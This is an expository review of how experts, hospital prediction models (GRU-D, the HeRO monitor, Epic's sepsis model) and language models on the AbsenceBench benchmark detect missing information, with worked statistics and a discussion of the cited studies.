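Slovic and colleagues' figures suggest a larger difference between mechanics and lay people than their conclusion that the mechanics were "almost as insensitive." By the simple measure, the mechanics made 41% of the adjustment they should have made, and the students made 16% on the same tree. Measured from the share that a person would give by ignoring the missing branches, the mechanics covered about 34% of the distance to the right answer and the students about 4%. These percentages are rough because the groups of mechanics were small and the "right answer" is only the average of what other mechanics said. A later fault-tree study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence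 in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, though they still failed to adjust completely.

The mechanics still did poorly. Those who saw the full tree attributed about a quarter of starting failures to ignition alone. Those who saw the shortened tree repaired ignition systems for a living, were explicitly warned that the list was probably incomplete, and had an "other" category for the missing causes, yet they assigned more than half of the missing share to the branches they were shown.

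*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible reasons, called availability, ambiguity and credibility. The availability explanation is that people do not think of causes that are not on the page. Ambiguity would matter if people were unsure where a cause belonged and so put some starter problems under "battery", for example. The credibility explanation is that people may assume that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. The original instructions gave them reason to do so, because they introduced the three remaining branches as "major deficiencies" that stop an engine from starting. A mechanic who took this at face value would conclude that anything left out was minor. In that case the experiment partly measured deference to the experimenter. But people at work also trust the forms and checklists that others give them, and a mechanic who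 disregards what he knows about ignition systems because a diagram omits them has made a mistake, whatever his motive.

In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures less likely overall than people who saw the full one, so the missing branches had distorted their estimates of the total as well as the shares.

### Why absences are hard to learn from

To notice an absence, an expert must have learned what it means. People and animals learn more easily that the presence of a feature signals something than that its absence does. This feature-positive effect also appears when people weigh evidence, as Cherubini and colleagues found among students.

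In the classic experiments, which Jenkins and Sainsbury published around 1970, pigeons saw two displays that were identical except that one had an extra mark. Some birds got food for pecking only when the mark was present, and others only when it was absent. The mark was equally informative for all of them. The first group learned to stop pecking at the display without the mark, but the second group mostly kept pecking at both displays.

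Jenkins and Sainsbury explained this by where the pigeons pecked. A bird that gets food when the mark is present learns to peck at the mark, and when the mark is gone it has nothing to aim at. A bird that gets food when the mark is absent can't peck at the absence, because an absence has no location, so it pecks at the parts that both displays share. Pecking there still brings food about half the time, so the bird has little reason to stop.

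Newman, Wolff and Hearst reported in 1980 that adults show the same asymmetry as pigeons, even though adults can put a rule about absence into words. The asymmetry suggests why a profession might accumulate more lore about visible signs, such as mottled skin, than about absences, such as calls that did not come. It also suggests a remedy, which is to list what should be present so that a missing item leaves a blank. For example, a radiologist who works through a fixed list of bones will reach the line for the second collarbone and find nothing to enter.

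### Knowing whether one would have seen it

Mazor argues that people can judge something missing only if they know they would have noticed it. Mazor and Fleming (2022) tested whether people need practice at a task to gain this self-knowledge. They had people search a screen for a target that was absent from the first displays, so nobody had yet learned how easy it was to spot. When the target would have stood out by its colour, people still concluded quickly that it was absent, however many other items were on the screen. They apparently knew in advance that they would have noticed such a target.

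People can reliably tell that they would notice a red dot among blue ones. Radiologists have more difficulty knowing what they would notice, because it depends on what they are looking for. Those who looked straight at the gorilla without noticing it could truthfully have said that they had examined that part of the lung. If they had then inferred that nothing odd was there, their mistake would have been to assume that they would have noticed it.

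Two identically worded radiology reports can imply very different probabilities that a patient has a mass, depending on what the radiologist was searching for. Suppose that 10% of patients in some group have a large breast mass, that radiologists never report a mass that isn't there, and that they miss real ones at the rates Williams and colleagues found. If the radiologist was searching only for lung nodules, a report that doesn't mention a mass lowers the probability of one from 10% to 0.066 / 0.966, or about 6.8%. If the radiologist was searching broadly, the same report lowers it to 0.003 / 0.903, or about 0.3%.

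Experts are not always good judges of how far their knowledge reaches. In a 1976 study that Slovic and colleagues recount, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. If the ranges had been as reliable as the engineers intended, and their errors independent, there would have been less than a 1% chance of all seven missing. Their errors were probably related, since they had all learned the same methods, but that also means someone who consults several experts can't count on one of them to notice what the others have left out.

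### Weighing the experiments against the field studies

Klein's interviews over-represent successes, while some of the medical evidence over-represents failures. Hults and colleagues open their review with cases such as a 15 cm piece of catheter that stayed in a patient for 12 years despite several X-rays and CT scans. Doctors write up such cases because something went wrong. Unlike the interviews and case reports, the experiments measure how often people miss something, but only in situations that researchers built to test for it.

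Researchers who study experts in the field have long complained that laboratory tasks leave out what experts rely on. The contents pages of Klein's *Decision Making in Action* (1993) list a chapter in which David Woods shows how to get beyond "spartan laboratory paradigms" without giving up rigour. The complaint applies to the fault tree experiment, because a mechanic normally has a car to listen to and would notice a starter that fails to turn, whether or not it is on a diagram. It applies less to the nodule search, in which practising radiologists read realistic scans and missed a mass that would have mattered to a patient. Even so, they lacked some information that a hospital would often provide, such as the patient's history and earlier scans. In Potchen's test, an earlier film showing two collarbones would have let radiologists look for the missing one by comparing films.

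Much of the conflict disappears if experts are fairly good at noticing when their own expectations fail, and much worse at noticing what a question or diagram supplied by someone else has left out. The Exocet commander had formed his own expectation, and the silence of the other ships bore directly on what he wanted to know, which was whether a missile was coming. The radiologists were answering someone else's question, about nodules or an annual check-up, and the missing or unexpected thing lay outside it. The mechanics were using a diagram someone else had drawn. A physician who reviews a note drafted by an AI system is in much the same position as the radiologists and mechanics.

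This fits the evidence, but these studies were not designed to test it. A direct test would ask some mechanics to list every cause they could think of before they saw the shortened tree. If they then gave "other" nearly its full share, the error would come from how the diagram directs attention rather than from gaps in the mechanics' knowledge.

Experts do know a good deal about what ought to be there. The mechanics allowed for the missing branches far better than the students did, and the neonatal nurses had learned cues that were not yet in their textbooks. But the experiments rule out the idea that experts apply this knowledge continuously. Whether they apply it depends heavily on what they are trying to find out at the time. For example, 34% of radiologists reported a breast mass under one instruction, and 97% reported the same mass under another. No single detection rate can therefore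 serve as the human standard for a machine to meet.

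## Hospital prediction systems that learn from measurements not taken

An electronic hospital record has a place for each test a patient could have had, so a test that nobody ordered leaves a blank. Programs that predict which patients will deteriorate can use these blanks as input. They don't face the problem that the mechanics with the shortened fault tree failed to solve, because someone has already listed the things that might be missing, and the programs only have to learn what each blank means.

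### What a blood test nobody ordered can reveal

Statisticians use the term "informative missingness" when the absence of a recorded value is itself evidence. For example, lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, and doctors mostly test for it when a patient worries them. If the record contains no lactate result, the most likely reason is that nobody was worried.

Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Informative Presence*, examined 6,039 stays on the general wards of a Korean hospital. In 217 of them, or 3.6%, the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or went to intensive care unexpectedly. Lactate results were missing for about 7% of these patients and for more than 80% of the others. If we take the second figure as exactly 80%, Bayes' theorem gives:

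P(deterioration | no lactate test) = (0.036 × 0.07) / (0.036 × 0.07 + 0.964 × 0.80) ≈ 0.003

For a patient who did have the test, the probability is about 0.15, whatever the result. The difference is probably smaller in most hospitals, because about 64% of these stays were in obstetrics and gynaecology, where many patients are fairly healthy.

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) is older but remains the largest study of this effect. It examined what predicted three-year survival among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 kinds of laboratory test (86%), simply having an order for the test was significantly associated with survival. In 118 of 174 tests (68%), the timing of the test (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind) predicted survival better than the result did.

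Patients whose white blood cell count was normal at 4 am survived less often (85.4%) than patients tested at 4 pm whose count was too high (91.4%) or too low (93.0%). Doctors rarely order a blood count at 4 am unless they think the patient is ill, so the time of the test reflects their judgment of the patient's condition.

A missing test can be a bad sign. Agniel and colleagues found 211 tests whose presence was associated with a higher risk of death, but also 22 whose presence was associated with a lower one, including cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine check-ups. A missing test can also be weak evidence. About a third of all patients had a white cell count, and 7.1% of them died, compared with 5.0% of patients overall, which implies a death rate of about 3.9% among patients without the test. The comparison between timing and results also somewhat overstates the value of timing,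 because the models were deliberately crude and did not include patients' diagnoses or medicines.

Many statistical methods need a number in every cell, so analysts often fill the blanks with estimates, which can destroy this information. Sim and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that makes the warning system they studied, measured the effect using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The system normally fills a blank with the patient's last value or, if there is none, with a healthy value, and its AUROC was 0.918. When they instead drew values from around the averages of patients who had been tested, the AUROC fell to 0.883. The average risk score of patients who stayed well rose from 7.7 to 10.6 out of 100, while the average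 for those who deteriorated barely changed.

Part of that loss may have come from giving the system inputs unlike those it was built for. A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing two models. One used age and five vital signs. The other was also given data on whether laboratory tests had been ordered, but not the results. This raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 0.849. The gain is small, but it can only have come from the pattern of ordering.

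### How GRU-D represents a missing measurement

A patient's record also changes over time, and a lactate result from ten minutes ago deserves more weight than one from yesterday. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* (Che, Purushotham and colleagues, 2016) introduces GRU-D, a method designed to account for this. GRU-D modifies the gated recurrent unit, a neural network that processes a record one time step at a time and carries forward a running summary called the hidden state.

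For each variable, GRU-D keeps a mask, m, which is 1 if someone measured the variable at that step and 0 if not. It also keeps δ, the time since the last measurement. The value that enters the network is:

input = m·x + (1 − m)·(γ·last value + (1 − γ)·mean)

Here x is the current measurement, and the mean is the average of that variable's measurements in the training data. The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as time passes:

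γ = exp(−max(0, w·δ + b))

The network learns w and b from the data, separately for each variable, because some readings go out of date faster than others.

Suppose a patient's last lactate was 4.0, the mean is 1.5, and six hours have passed without a new test. If w is 0.1 per hour and b is zero, γ = exp(−0.6) ≈ 0.549, and since m = 0:

input = 0.549 × 4.0 + 0.451 × 1.5 ≈ 2.87

After 24 hours without a test, the input would be about 1.73, close to the mean. If someone then took a new measurement, m would become 1 and the estimate would drop out of the formula. The design assumes that the body tends to return to its usual state and that an old reading gradually becomes less relevant.

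The filled-in value of 2.87 looks like any other measurement, so GRU-D also passes the mask to the network. An ordinary gated recurrent unit computes each update from a weighted sum of the current inputs and the previous hidden state. GRU-D adds the mask to that sum, with separate weights. If patients without a lactate test usually survive, training can set those weights so that a 0 for lactate in the mask lowers the predicted risk. A second learned decay shrinks the hidden state before each update, so the network's summary of the patient also fades when measurements stop arriving.

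Che and colleagues tested the method on two sets of intensive-care records. The larger set, from the public database MIMIC-III, had 19,714 admissions with 99 variables over the first 48 hours. The task was to predict which patients would later die in hospital. The table gives the AUROC for four ways of handling missing values in the same kind of network.

| Treatment of missing values | MIMIC-III | PhysioNet |
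|---|---|---|
| Fill with the mean | 0.819 | 0.820 |
| Repeat the last value | 0.825 | 0.816 |
| Fill with the mean, and add the mask and elapsed time as extra inputs | 0.838 | 0.816 |
| GRU-D | 0.853 | 0.842 |

In the PhysioNet records, simply adding the mask and elapsed time to the network's inputs did not help, so giving a network information about missing measurements does not guarantee that it will use that information well.

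These results alone can't show that GRU-D learned from absence, because the decay may also give better estimates of the missing values. Che and colleagues separated the two explanations in a further experiment. They deleted values from complete recordings of people gesturing to make four versions, all with the same share of missing data but differing in how closely the deletions were correlated with the kind of gesture. Networks that ignored the mask did about equally well on all four, while those that used it gained most when the correlation was high.

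A statistical system can learn from past cases what an absence means, which is roughly how experts acquire their expectations. But GRU-D doesn't have to discover that something could be absent, because its designers chose the 99 variables, and it has no mask for a sign outside that list. The mask is also 0 both when nobody ordered a test and when the laboratory lost the result. A nurse waiting for the laboratory to call can tell these cases apart because she knows that someone sent a sample, but GRU-D would need a separate input recording the order.

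### A heart rate that varies too little

In other cases every measurement is present but a normal pattern is missing. A healthy newborn's heart rate varies continually. In premature babies, this variation often shrinks and the heart briefly slows from time to time in the hours or days before doctors diagnose sepsis, the illness that the experienced nurse recognized at a glance.

The HeRO monitor, a bedside device, turns these changes into a score that estimates the baby's risk of sepsis over the next 24 hours as a multiple of the average risk. It combines the spread of the intervals between heartbeats with a measure of the brief slowings and a measure of irregularity. The slowings are visible events, so the score does not depend only on what is missing. According to *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis*, a 2024 commentary, the average score rose noticeably near diagnosis, while the average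 heart rate rose only from 159 to 160 beats per minute, a change that a nurse watching for a fast pulse would be unlikely to notice.

*Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring* (Moorman, Carlo and colleagues, 2011) reports a randomised trial of the monitor in 3,003 babies who weighed less than 1,500 grams at birth, in nine intensive care units. The monitor calculated a score for every baby, but staff could see it for only half of them. The researchers told staff that a rising score should prompt an examination, and left them to decide what to do next. The death rate was 10.2% among babies whose scores were hidden and 8.1% among those whose scores were displayed (hazard ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.99).

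The mortality result is encouraging but not conclusive. Mortality was one of four secondary outcomes, and the result only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.04). The main outcome was the number of days, out of 120, that a baby was alive and off a ventilator. It averaged 95.9 when the score was displayed and 93.6 when it wasn't, a difference that could have been due to chance (P = 0.08).

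The lower death rate after infection makes the benefit more believable. Within 30 days of a first proven sepsis episode, 10.0% of babies in the display group died, against 16.1% in the other group. Staff who saw the scores took about 10% more blood cultures but didn't find more infections, with proven sepsis in 358 babies in the display group and 379 in the other. This matters because finding more mild infections would have lowered the death rate among infected babies without saving anyone.

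Later studies have mostly reanalyzed data from the same babies. In *Septicemia mortality reduction in neonates in a heart rate characteristics monitoring trial*, Fairchild, Schelonka and colleagues examined deaths from bloodstream infection. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival* (2022) summarizes the later analyses, which put mortality after infection at 11.8% with the display and 19.6% without, and found that more of the infected babies in the display group survived without neurodevelopmental impairment. These analyses help explain the original result but can't replicate it. A 2024 review, *Diagnosis and Management of Neonatal Bacterial Sepsis*, adds that the score's predictive value depends strongly on how premature the baby is, so the same score can call for different responses.

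### Whether the models borrow clinicians' suspicion

The heart monitor's data come from the baby regardless of what the staff believe, but a model that uses test orders gets part of its data from the staff. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, and the model raises its risk score because of that order, the doctor learns nothing new. The model's predictions may still be accurate and could help a manager decide where to send extra nurses, but they would not help anyone find the patients whom clinicians had overlooked.

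One way to test for this is to discard every prediction made after clinicians began to act. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the first sepsis model from Epic Systems this way. Many American hospitals use Epic's record software. The model's predictors included antibiotics. The researchers studied 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs that clinicians had recognized the illness.

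| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before clinicians' first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the strictest limit, five percent of the model's flags were correct, the same share a hospital would get by flagging patients at random.

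The Epic model's reliance on clinicians' suspicion does not explain the whole decline. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Earlier predictions are harder because the patient is less obviously ill and the record contains less information. The Epic model's AUROC fell by about 0.06 more, from 0.62 to 0.47, and this extra drop is better evidence of reliance on clinicians' suspicion than the full decline.

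Epic's second version, released in 2022, has done much better. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals train or adjust it on their own records. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the version they tested accepts missing values directly, except for oxygen support, where a blank counts as breathing room air. Such tree programs usually learn from the training data which branch a patient with a missing value should follow, so they can use the fact that a value is missing without a separate mask.

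Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and from 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Among the cases the model caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. The updated model improves on the first version, which more than 100 health care organizations were still using in August 2025.

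Dutta and colleagues found less consistent results in 198,494 encounters at a Massachusetts hospital group, where clinicians could not see the scores and so could not react to them. Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, the AUROC was 0.89. It did not fall when they counted only predictions from before blood cultures or antibiotics, but it was 0.75 when they counted only those from before the first lactate order. They conclude that performance did not significantly degrade, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.75. But a measure of the model's precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38 under the same restriction, so the restriction may have changed the mix of patients as well as removing clinicians' suspicion. Wong and colleagues' smaller decline, with lactate orders included, suggests that borrowing clinicians' suspicion is no longer the main source of the model's accuracy.

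The second version still raises many false alarms. At the threshold that Dutta and colleagues judged best balanced, it detected 82% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 19% of other patients. Because sepsis was rare, only about one flag in nine was correct. The system also depends on a blood count, which staff may not have taken yet. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the count is missing, and Wong and colleagues had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases for that reason.

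### What the tests cannot settle

Orders for antibiotics, cultures and lactate are only the most obvious signs that clinicians suspect sepsis. A worried nurse may first take a patient's temperature more often, and a doctor may repeat a routine blood count. A model that uses laboratory values and nursing records can learn from these extra measurements too. Clinicians may also recognize sepsis well before its official onset. In the survey behind *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before official onset. All eight patients had sepsis, though, and clinicians may suspect it sooner when reading such a set of cases than they would on a busy ward.

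Using the model can also change what a missing test means. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* (2025) describes the risk of a feedback loop. For example, a low risk score might reassure a doctor, who then does not order a lactate test, and the missing test keeps the score low. A policy change could also make the scores wrong. If a hospital began testing every patient's lactate on admission, a test would no longer indicate that a doctor was worried, and a model trained on the old records would overestimate the risk of healthy patients until it was retrained.

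The hardest problem is how researchers identify sepsis. The definition Wong and colleagues used requires a culture and antibiotics, so it leaves out patients with sepsis whom nobody tested or treated. If the model flagged such a patient, the study would count the flag as a false alarm. Yet a system that noticed more than clinicians would be most useful for these patients. The heart-rate trial avoided the problem by counting deaths, which are recorded whether or not anyone suspected an infection. Dutta and colleagues could cite only one study suggesting that Epic's model saves lives. They considered that study, a before-and-after comparison of the model's first version, highly prone to bias.

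## AbsenceBench: finding deleted lines when the original is supplied

When someone deletes a line from a poem, no blank space marks the gap, as it would in a hospital record for a test that nobody ordered. The remaining lines may read perfectly well, but comparing them with the complete poem will reveal the deletion, which makes this the simplest of the four kinds. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could make this comparison, and even the best models of the time made many mistakes.

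Each test item contains an original document and a copy from which the researchers deleted about 10% of the elements at random. The model has to list exactly which elements are missing. The documents are poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, sequences of numbers, and GitHub pull requests, which are code edits that programmers propose to a shared project. For the poems, the prompt describes the copy as a student's recitation from memory, which may be missing some lines.

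An average item has about 5,000 tokens, counting both versions. Fu and colleagues report 4,302 items, but the project's documentation, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *AbsenceBench* (2025), lists 1,191 poems, 1,200 number sequences and 887 code changes, for a total of 3,278.

### How the scoring works

A model could catch every deleted line by copying out the whole original. To prevent this, Fu and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines recall, the share of deleted lines that the model names, with precision, the share of the lines it names that are really missing. Suppose someone removes 10 lines from a poem and the model names 12 lines, of which 7 are right. Recall is 7/10 = 0.70, precision is 7/12 ≈ 0.58, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean:

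F1 = 2 × 0.70 × 0.58 / (0.70 + 0.58) = 2 × 7 / (10 + 12) ≈ 0.64

If the poem had 100 lines and the model copied them all, recall would be perfect, but F1 would be only 2 × 10 / (10 + 100) ≈ 0.18.

Recall is a detection rate, with each deleted line counted as a case, but precision differs from the false-alarm rate. In the example, the model wrongly names 5 of the 90 lines still in the copy, so its false-alarm rate is under 6%, even though 5 of its 12 answers are wrong. The F1 score also doesn't measure how often a model would report missing lines in a complete copy.

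### The 2025 scores

Fu and colleagues tested 14 models, some both with and without reasoning tokens. The table gives selected results as F1 scores out of 100.

| Model | Average | Code changes | Poems | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2 | 30.9 | 87.3 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6 | 40.0 | 72.7 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 35.7 | 73.5 | 91.4 |
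| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6 | 26.2 | 79.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 36.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 30.4 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 29.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 17.3 | 4.9 | 21.9 |

No model scored above 71.2 on average or above 40.0 on code changes. Mixtral came last, but it had a perfect score with texts of similar length on the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model looks for out-of-place information in a long text.

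Reasoning slightly raised the average score of the two models that Fu and colleagues tested with and without it, from about 65.2 to 70.4, a relative gain of 7.9%. It also took about 8,000 extra tokens per item, which is more than the item contains. Gemini generated 5.7 reasoning tokens for every token in the original document. Fu and colleagues suspect that models were writing the document out again to find the gaps. That would work here because comparing the original and the copy line by line would reveal each gap, but it would not help a model notice a missing fact that nobody had written down.

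In a version of the test that varied the share of deleted elements from zero to a half, the models surprisingly scored worse when fewer elements were missing, especially in poems and number sequences. Fu and colleagues suggest that heavier deletion removes more consecutive lines, so a model that has found the start of a gap can keep copying from the original until it reaches a line that wasn't deleted. Scattered single deletions would force it to stop and start again.

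The scoring could produce the same pattern by itself. A model that always catches 80% of deleted lines and wrongly names 5% of the others would score higher when more lines are missing. If 10 lines of a 100-line poem are missing, it names 8 correctly and 4.5 wrongly on average, for an F1 of about 0.71. If 40 are missing, it names 32 correctly and 3 wrongly, for an F1 of about 0.85. The score rises because there are more deleted lines to find and fewer remaining lines to name by mistake. Reporting recall and precision separately at each deletion rate would show how much of the pattern reflects a real change in the model's ability to detect deletions.

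### Inserted lines are much easier

Fu and colleagues also tested three models on copies with lines added instead of deleted. All three scored about 99.5 on poems and between 86.2 and 97.1 on code changes. Across both types of document, the models averaged about 95.6 for insertions and 38.8 for deletions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry in AI systems that check clinical notes.

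The comparison was unfair in one respect, because the added lines came from a Harry Potter dataset and the prompt included that fact. A model could find a line about Hogwarts in a Victorian poem without looking at the original, but it had to compare the two versions to find a deleted line.

*The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, fixed most of this problem. It used inserted lines written to suit each type of document, such as invented clauses for contracts and invented code for code changes, and did not tell the models what the lines were about. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku still scored near the maximum on insertions in code changes, while Tong and colleagues describe their detection of deletions as "far from ceiling". The asymmetry therefore does not depend on the use of Harry Potter. However, an invented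 line may still look slightly out of place, which would make insertions easier to detect than deletions.

### Does attention have nothing to attend to?

Fu and colleagues propose that deleted lines are difficult to find because attention can match the keys of an inserted line but has no keys to match where a line is missing. Jenkins and Sainsbury gave a similar explanation for pigeons, which they thought learn poorly from a missing mark because an absence has no location to peck at.

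The deleted line does have keys, because the prompt also contains the original, but nothing in the copy marks where the line used to be. This could matter because attention normally covers only earlier tokens, and the copy comes after the original. When the model processes an inserted line, it can search the original and find no match, and the line's tokens can carry that information forward. With a deletion, every line in the copy has a match. The model then has to detect that two neighbouring lines in the copy were not neighbours in the original, or go back through the original when it answers and check each line against the copy. Attention could do either, but both take more steps than finding a line with no match.

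An experiment would test this account by giving a model two versions of a poem, one with lines A, B and C and the other with only A and C. B is a deletion if the full version comes first and the prompt calls it the original, and an insertion if the short version comes first and is called the original. The texts and the correct answer are the same in both cases, so a large difference in scores would have to come from the order and the wording, not from how odd the line looks.

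Fu and colleagues did find that the placement of the document labels matters for poems. Their usual prompt labels each document as the original or the recitation before presenting it. When they moved the labels to after both documents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poems fell from 78.8 to 66.1, and the other two models they tried also did worse, even though the prompt still began with the instruction to look for missing lines. The move made little difference on code changes.

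There is also direct evidence that attention can register some absences. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes "absence rules" in the first attention layer of a language model. In one example, a certain token normally activates a feature (a pattern of activity inside the model), but the word "twitter" draws attention away from that token and suppresses the feature. If the feature is active, this implies that "twitter" is not in the text.

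This works because attention weights must add up to 1. Suppose the usual token has an attention score of 2 and contributes +1 to the feature, while "twitter" has a score of 4 and contributes −1. If only the usual token is there, it gets all the weight and the feature's value is 1. If "twitter" is there too, the usual token's weight drops to e² / (e² + e⁴) ≈ 0.12, and the value becomes 0.12 − 0.88 = −0.76.

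The claim that attention cannot represent absence is therefore too strong. But the rule concerns a particular word whose effect the model learned in training, much as GRU-D, the hospital prediction method, can use only the blanks for variables on its list. A line deleted from an unfamiliar poem could be anything, so the model would not have learned a rule of this kind for it.

### What the placeholder test can show

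To test their explanation, Fu and colleagues put a marker in the copy wherever they had deleted something. They tried two markers, the phrase "&lt;missing line&gt;" and a row of ten underscores. The table shows the average F1 scores.

| Model | No marker | Ten underlines | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |

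The phrase raised scores by an average of 41.9% in relative terms, or about 18 points. Fu and colleagues also report a mean relative gain of 35.7% over both markers. They take the improvement as initial evidence that the lack of anything to attend to is "at least one aspect of this problem."

The evidence is weak because a marker not only gives attention a token to match but also shows where each deletion is and how many there are. Instead of searching for gaps, the model only has to look up which line in the original stands between two known neighbours. That would be easier even for a person, who has no attention mechanism of this kind. A better control would put the same neutral marker between every pair of lines in the copy. Attention would then have something to match at every possible gap, but the markers would not show which gaps were real. If scores still rose, the explanation would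 be much more convincing.

The scores with markers are also too low for the explanation to be complete. With every gap labelled, GPT-4.1-mini scored 50.4 on poems, compared with 99.5 when it was looking for inserted lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.9 on code changes, the best result of the three. Much of the difficulty must come from retrieving the right lines from the original and listing only those.

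Markers wouldn't solve the problem either, since whoever inserts them must already know where the gaps are. If the remaining lines are exact copies, a short program could do the whole task in time proportional to the length of the documents, as Fu and colleagues point out. It would compare the two versions line by line, starting with the first line of each. If the two lines match, it moves to the next line in both. If they don't, it reports the line from the original as missing and moves to the next line in the original only. A model that can write and run code could use such a program, so a model that scores low on the test might still succeed at this job in practice.

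### How newer models have done

AbsenceBench's leaderboard is out of date. In June 2026, the top entries on its *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* page were still Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More recent scores come from research done for other purposes.

*Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI agents could reproduce published tests. One agent read the AbsenceBench paper, wrote new code for the test, and ran all 3,278 items on Claude 4 Sonnet, a successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model averaged 81.1, scoring 98.6 on poems, 100 on number sequences and 44.7 on code changes.

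The first two scores suggest that this part of the test is no longer very difficult, but they are not directly comparable with the 2025 results. In the agent's first full run, the model stopped following the instructions on long prompts, and the pooled score for all items was only 71.3. The agent then divided the work into chunks of 80 rows, checked that each chunk came back complete and in order, and repeated some of them. The pooled score rose to 96.1. Some of the improvement over 2025 may therefore have come from this procedure rather than the newer model.

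On code changes, Claude 4 Sonnet had a recall of 99.9% but a precision of under 29%. It named practically every deleted line, but also many lines that were still there. An average code change had 3.8 deleted lines, and the model named 13.1. If its attention could not register gaps, it should have missed deletions. Fu and colleagues do not report recall and precision separately, so it is not clear whether the 2025 models also did badly on code because they named lines that were still there.

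The wording of the prompt affected the number of false alarms. The agent's code used Fu and colleagues' prompt, which tells the model to consider only changed lines and ignore the surrounding code. In a second version of the experiment with a more general prompt, recall was still 92.6%, but the model named an average of 26.1 lines per item and its score fell to 23.4. Two users of the same model could therefore reach quite different conclusions about how well it finds missing code.

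Tong and colleagues' results also suggest that gaps are only part of the problem with code. Their main experiment inserted spaces inside words, as often happens when software extracts text from a scanned document. A moderate number of spaces made deletions harder to find in contracts and maths problems, but a few spaces made them easier to find in code changes. When the spaces always came after the first character of an unbroken string, scores on code kept rising as the researchers added more. Tong and colleagues think the spaces break up long names such as "getUserByEmailAndPassword" into pieces that models can process more easily. The spaces don't mark deletions, so at least some of the errors must have come from trouble matching the lines themselves.

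Reasoning still did not reliably help. Tong and colleagues tested two models on contracts with and without it. GPT-5.2 scored higher with reasoning at every level of added spaces, whereas Gemini 3.0 Flash gained nothing in most conditions and sometimes scored lower.

### Beyond an exact copy

Fu and colleagues warn that solving AbsenceBench will not be enough to show that a new generation of models can handle omissions. The test supplies the original, preserves the order of the lines, and removes exact strings of text. The model is also told to look for missing lines, whereas nobody told the Exocet commander to look for missing information. Later studies have relaxed some of these conditions.

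Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, removed the help that comes from order. They included a task based on AbsenceBench in a set of 22, along with a harder one in which the passages of both versions are shuffled. If the passages are in order, a checker can compare each one with its counterpart, so 100 passages take about 100 comparisons. If they are shuffled, any passage might match any other, and checking every pair takes up to 10,000. (A program could avoid this by sorting the passages first, as long as the matching ones are identical.)

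Singhal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately on each task. They put the ordered task in a group of 12 tasks whose difficulty grows in proportion to the text's length, and the shuffled task in a group of 10 whose difficulty grows faster. As the text grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.79 in the first group and from 0.85 to 0.51 in the second.

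The researchers also tried a form of attention that takes less computation: each passage attends only to itself, while the question and answer can attend to everything. This made almost no difference to any task in the first group, including the ordered one, but it lowered scores on the shuffled task. Direct attention between the original and the copy therefore seems to matter little when a trained model can rely on order. The evidence is indirect, because three quarters of this model's layers use a different mechanism, which the researchers left unchanged.

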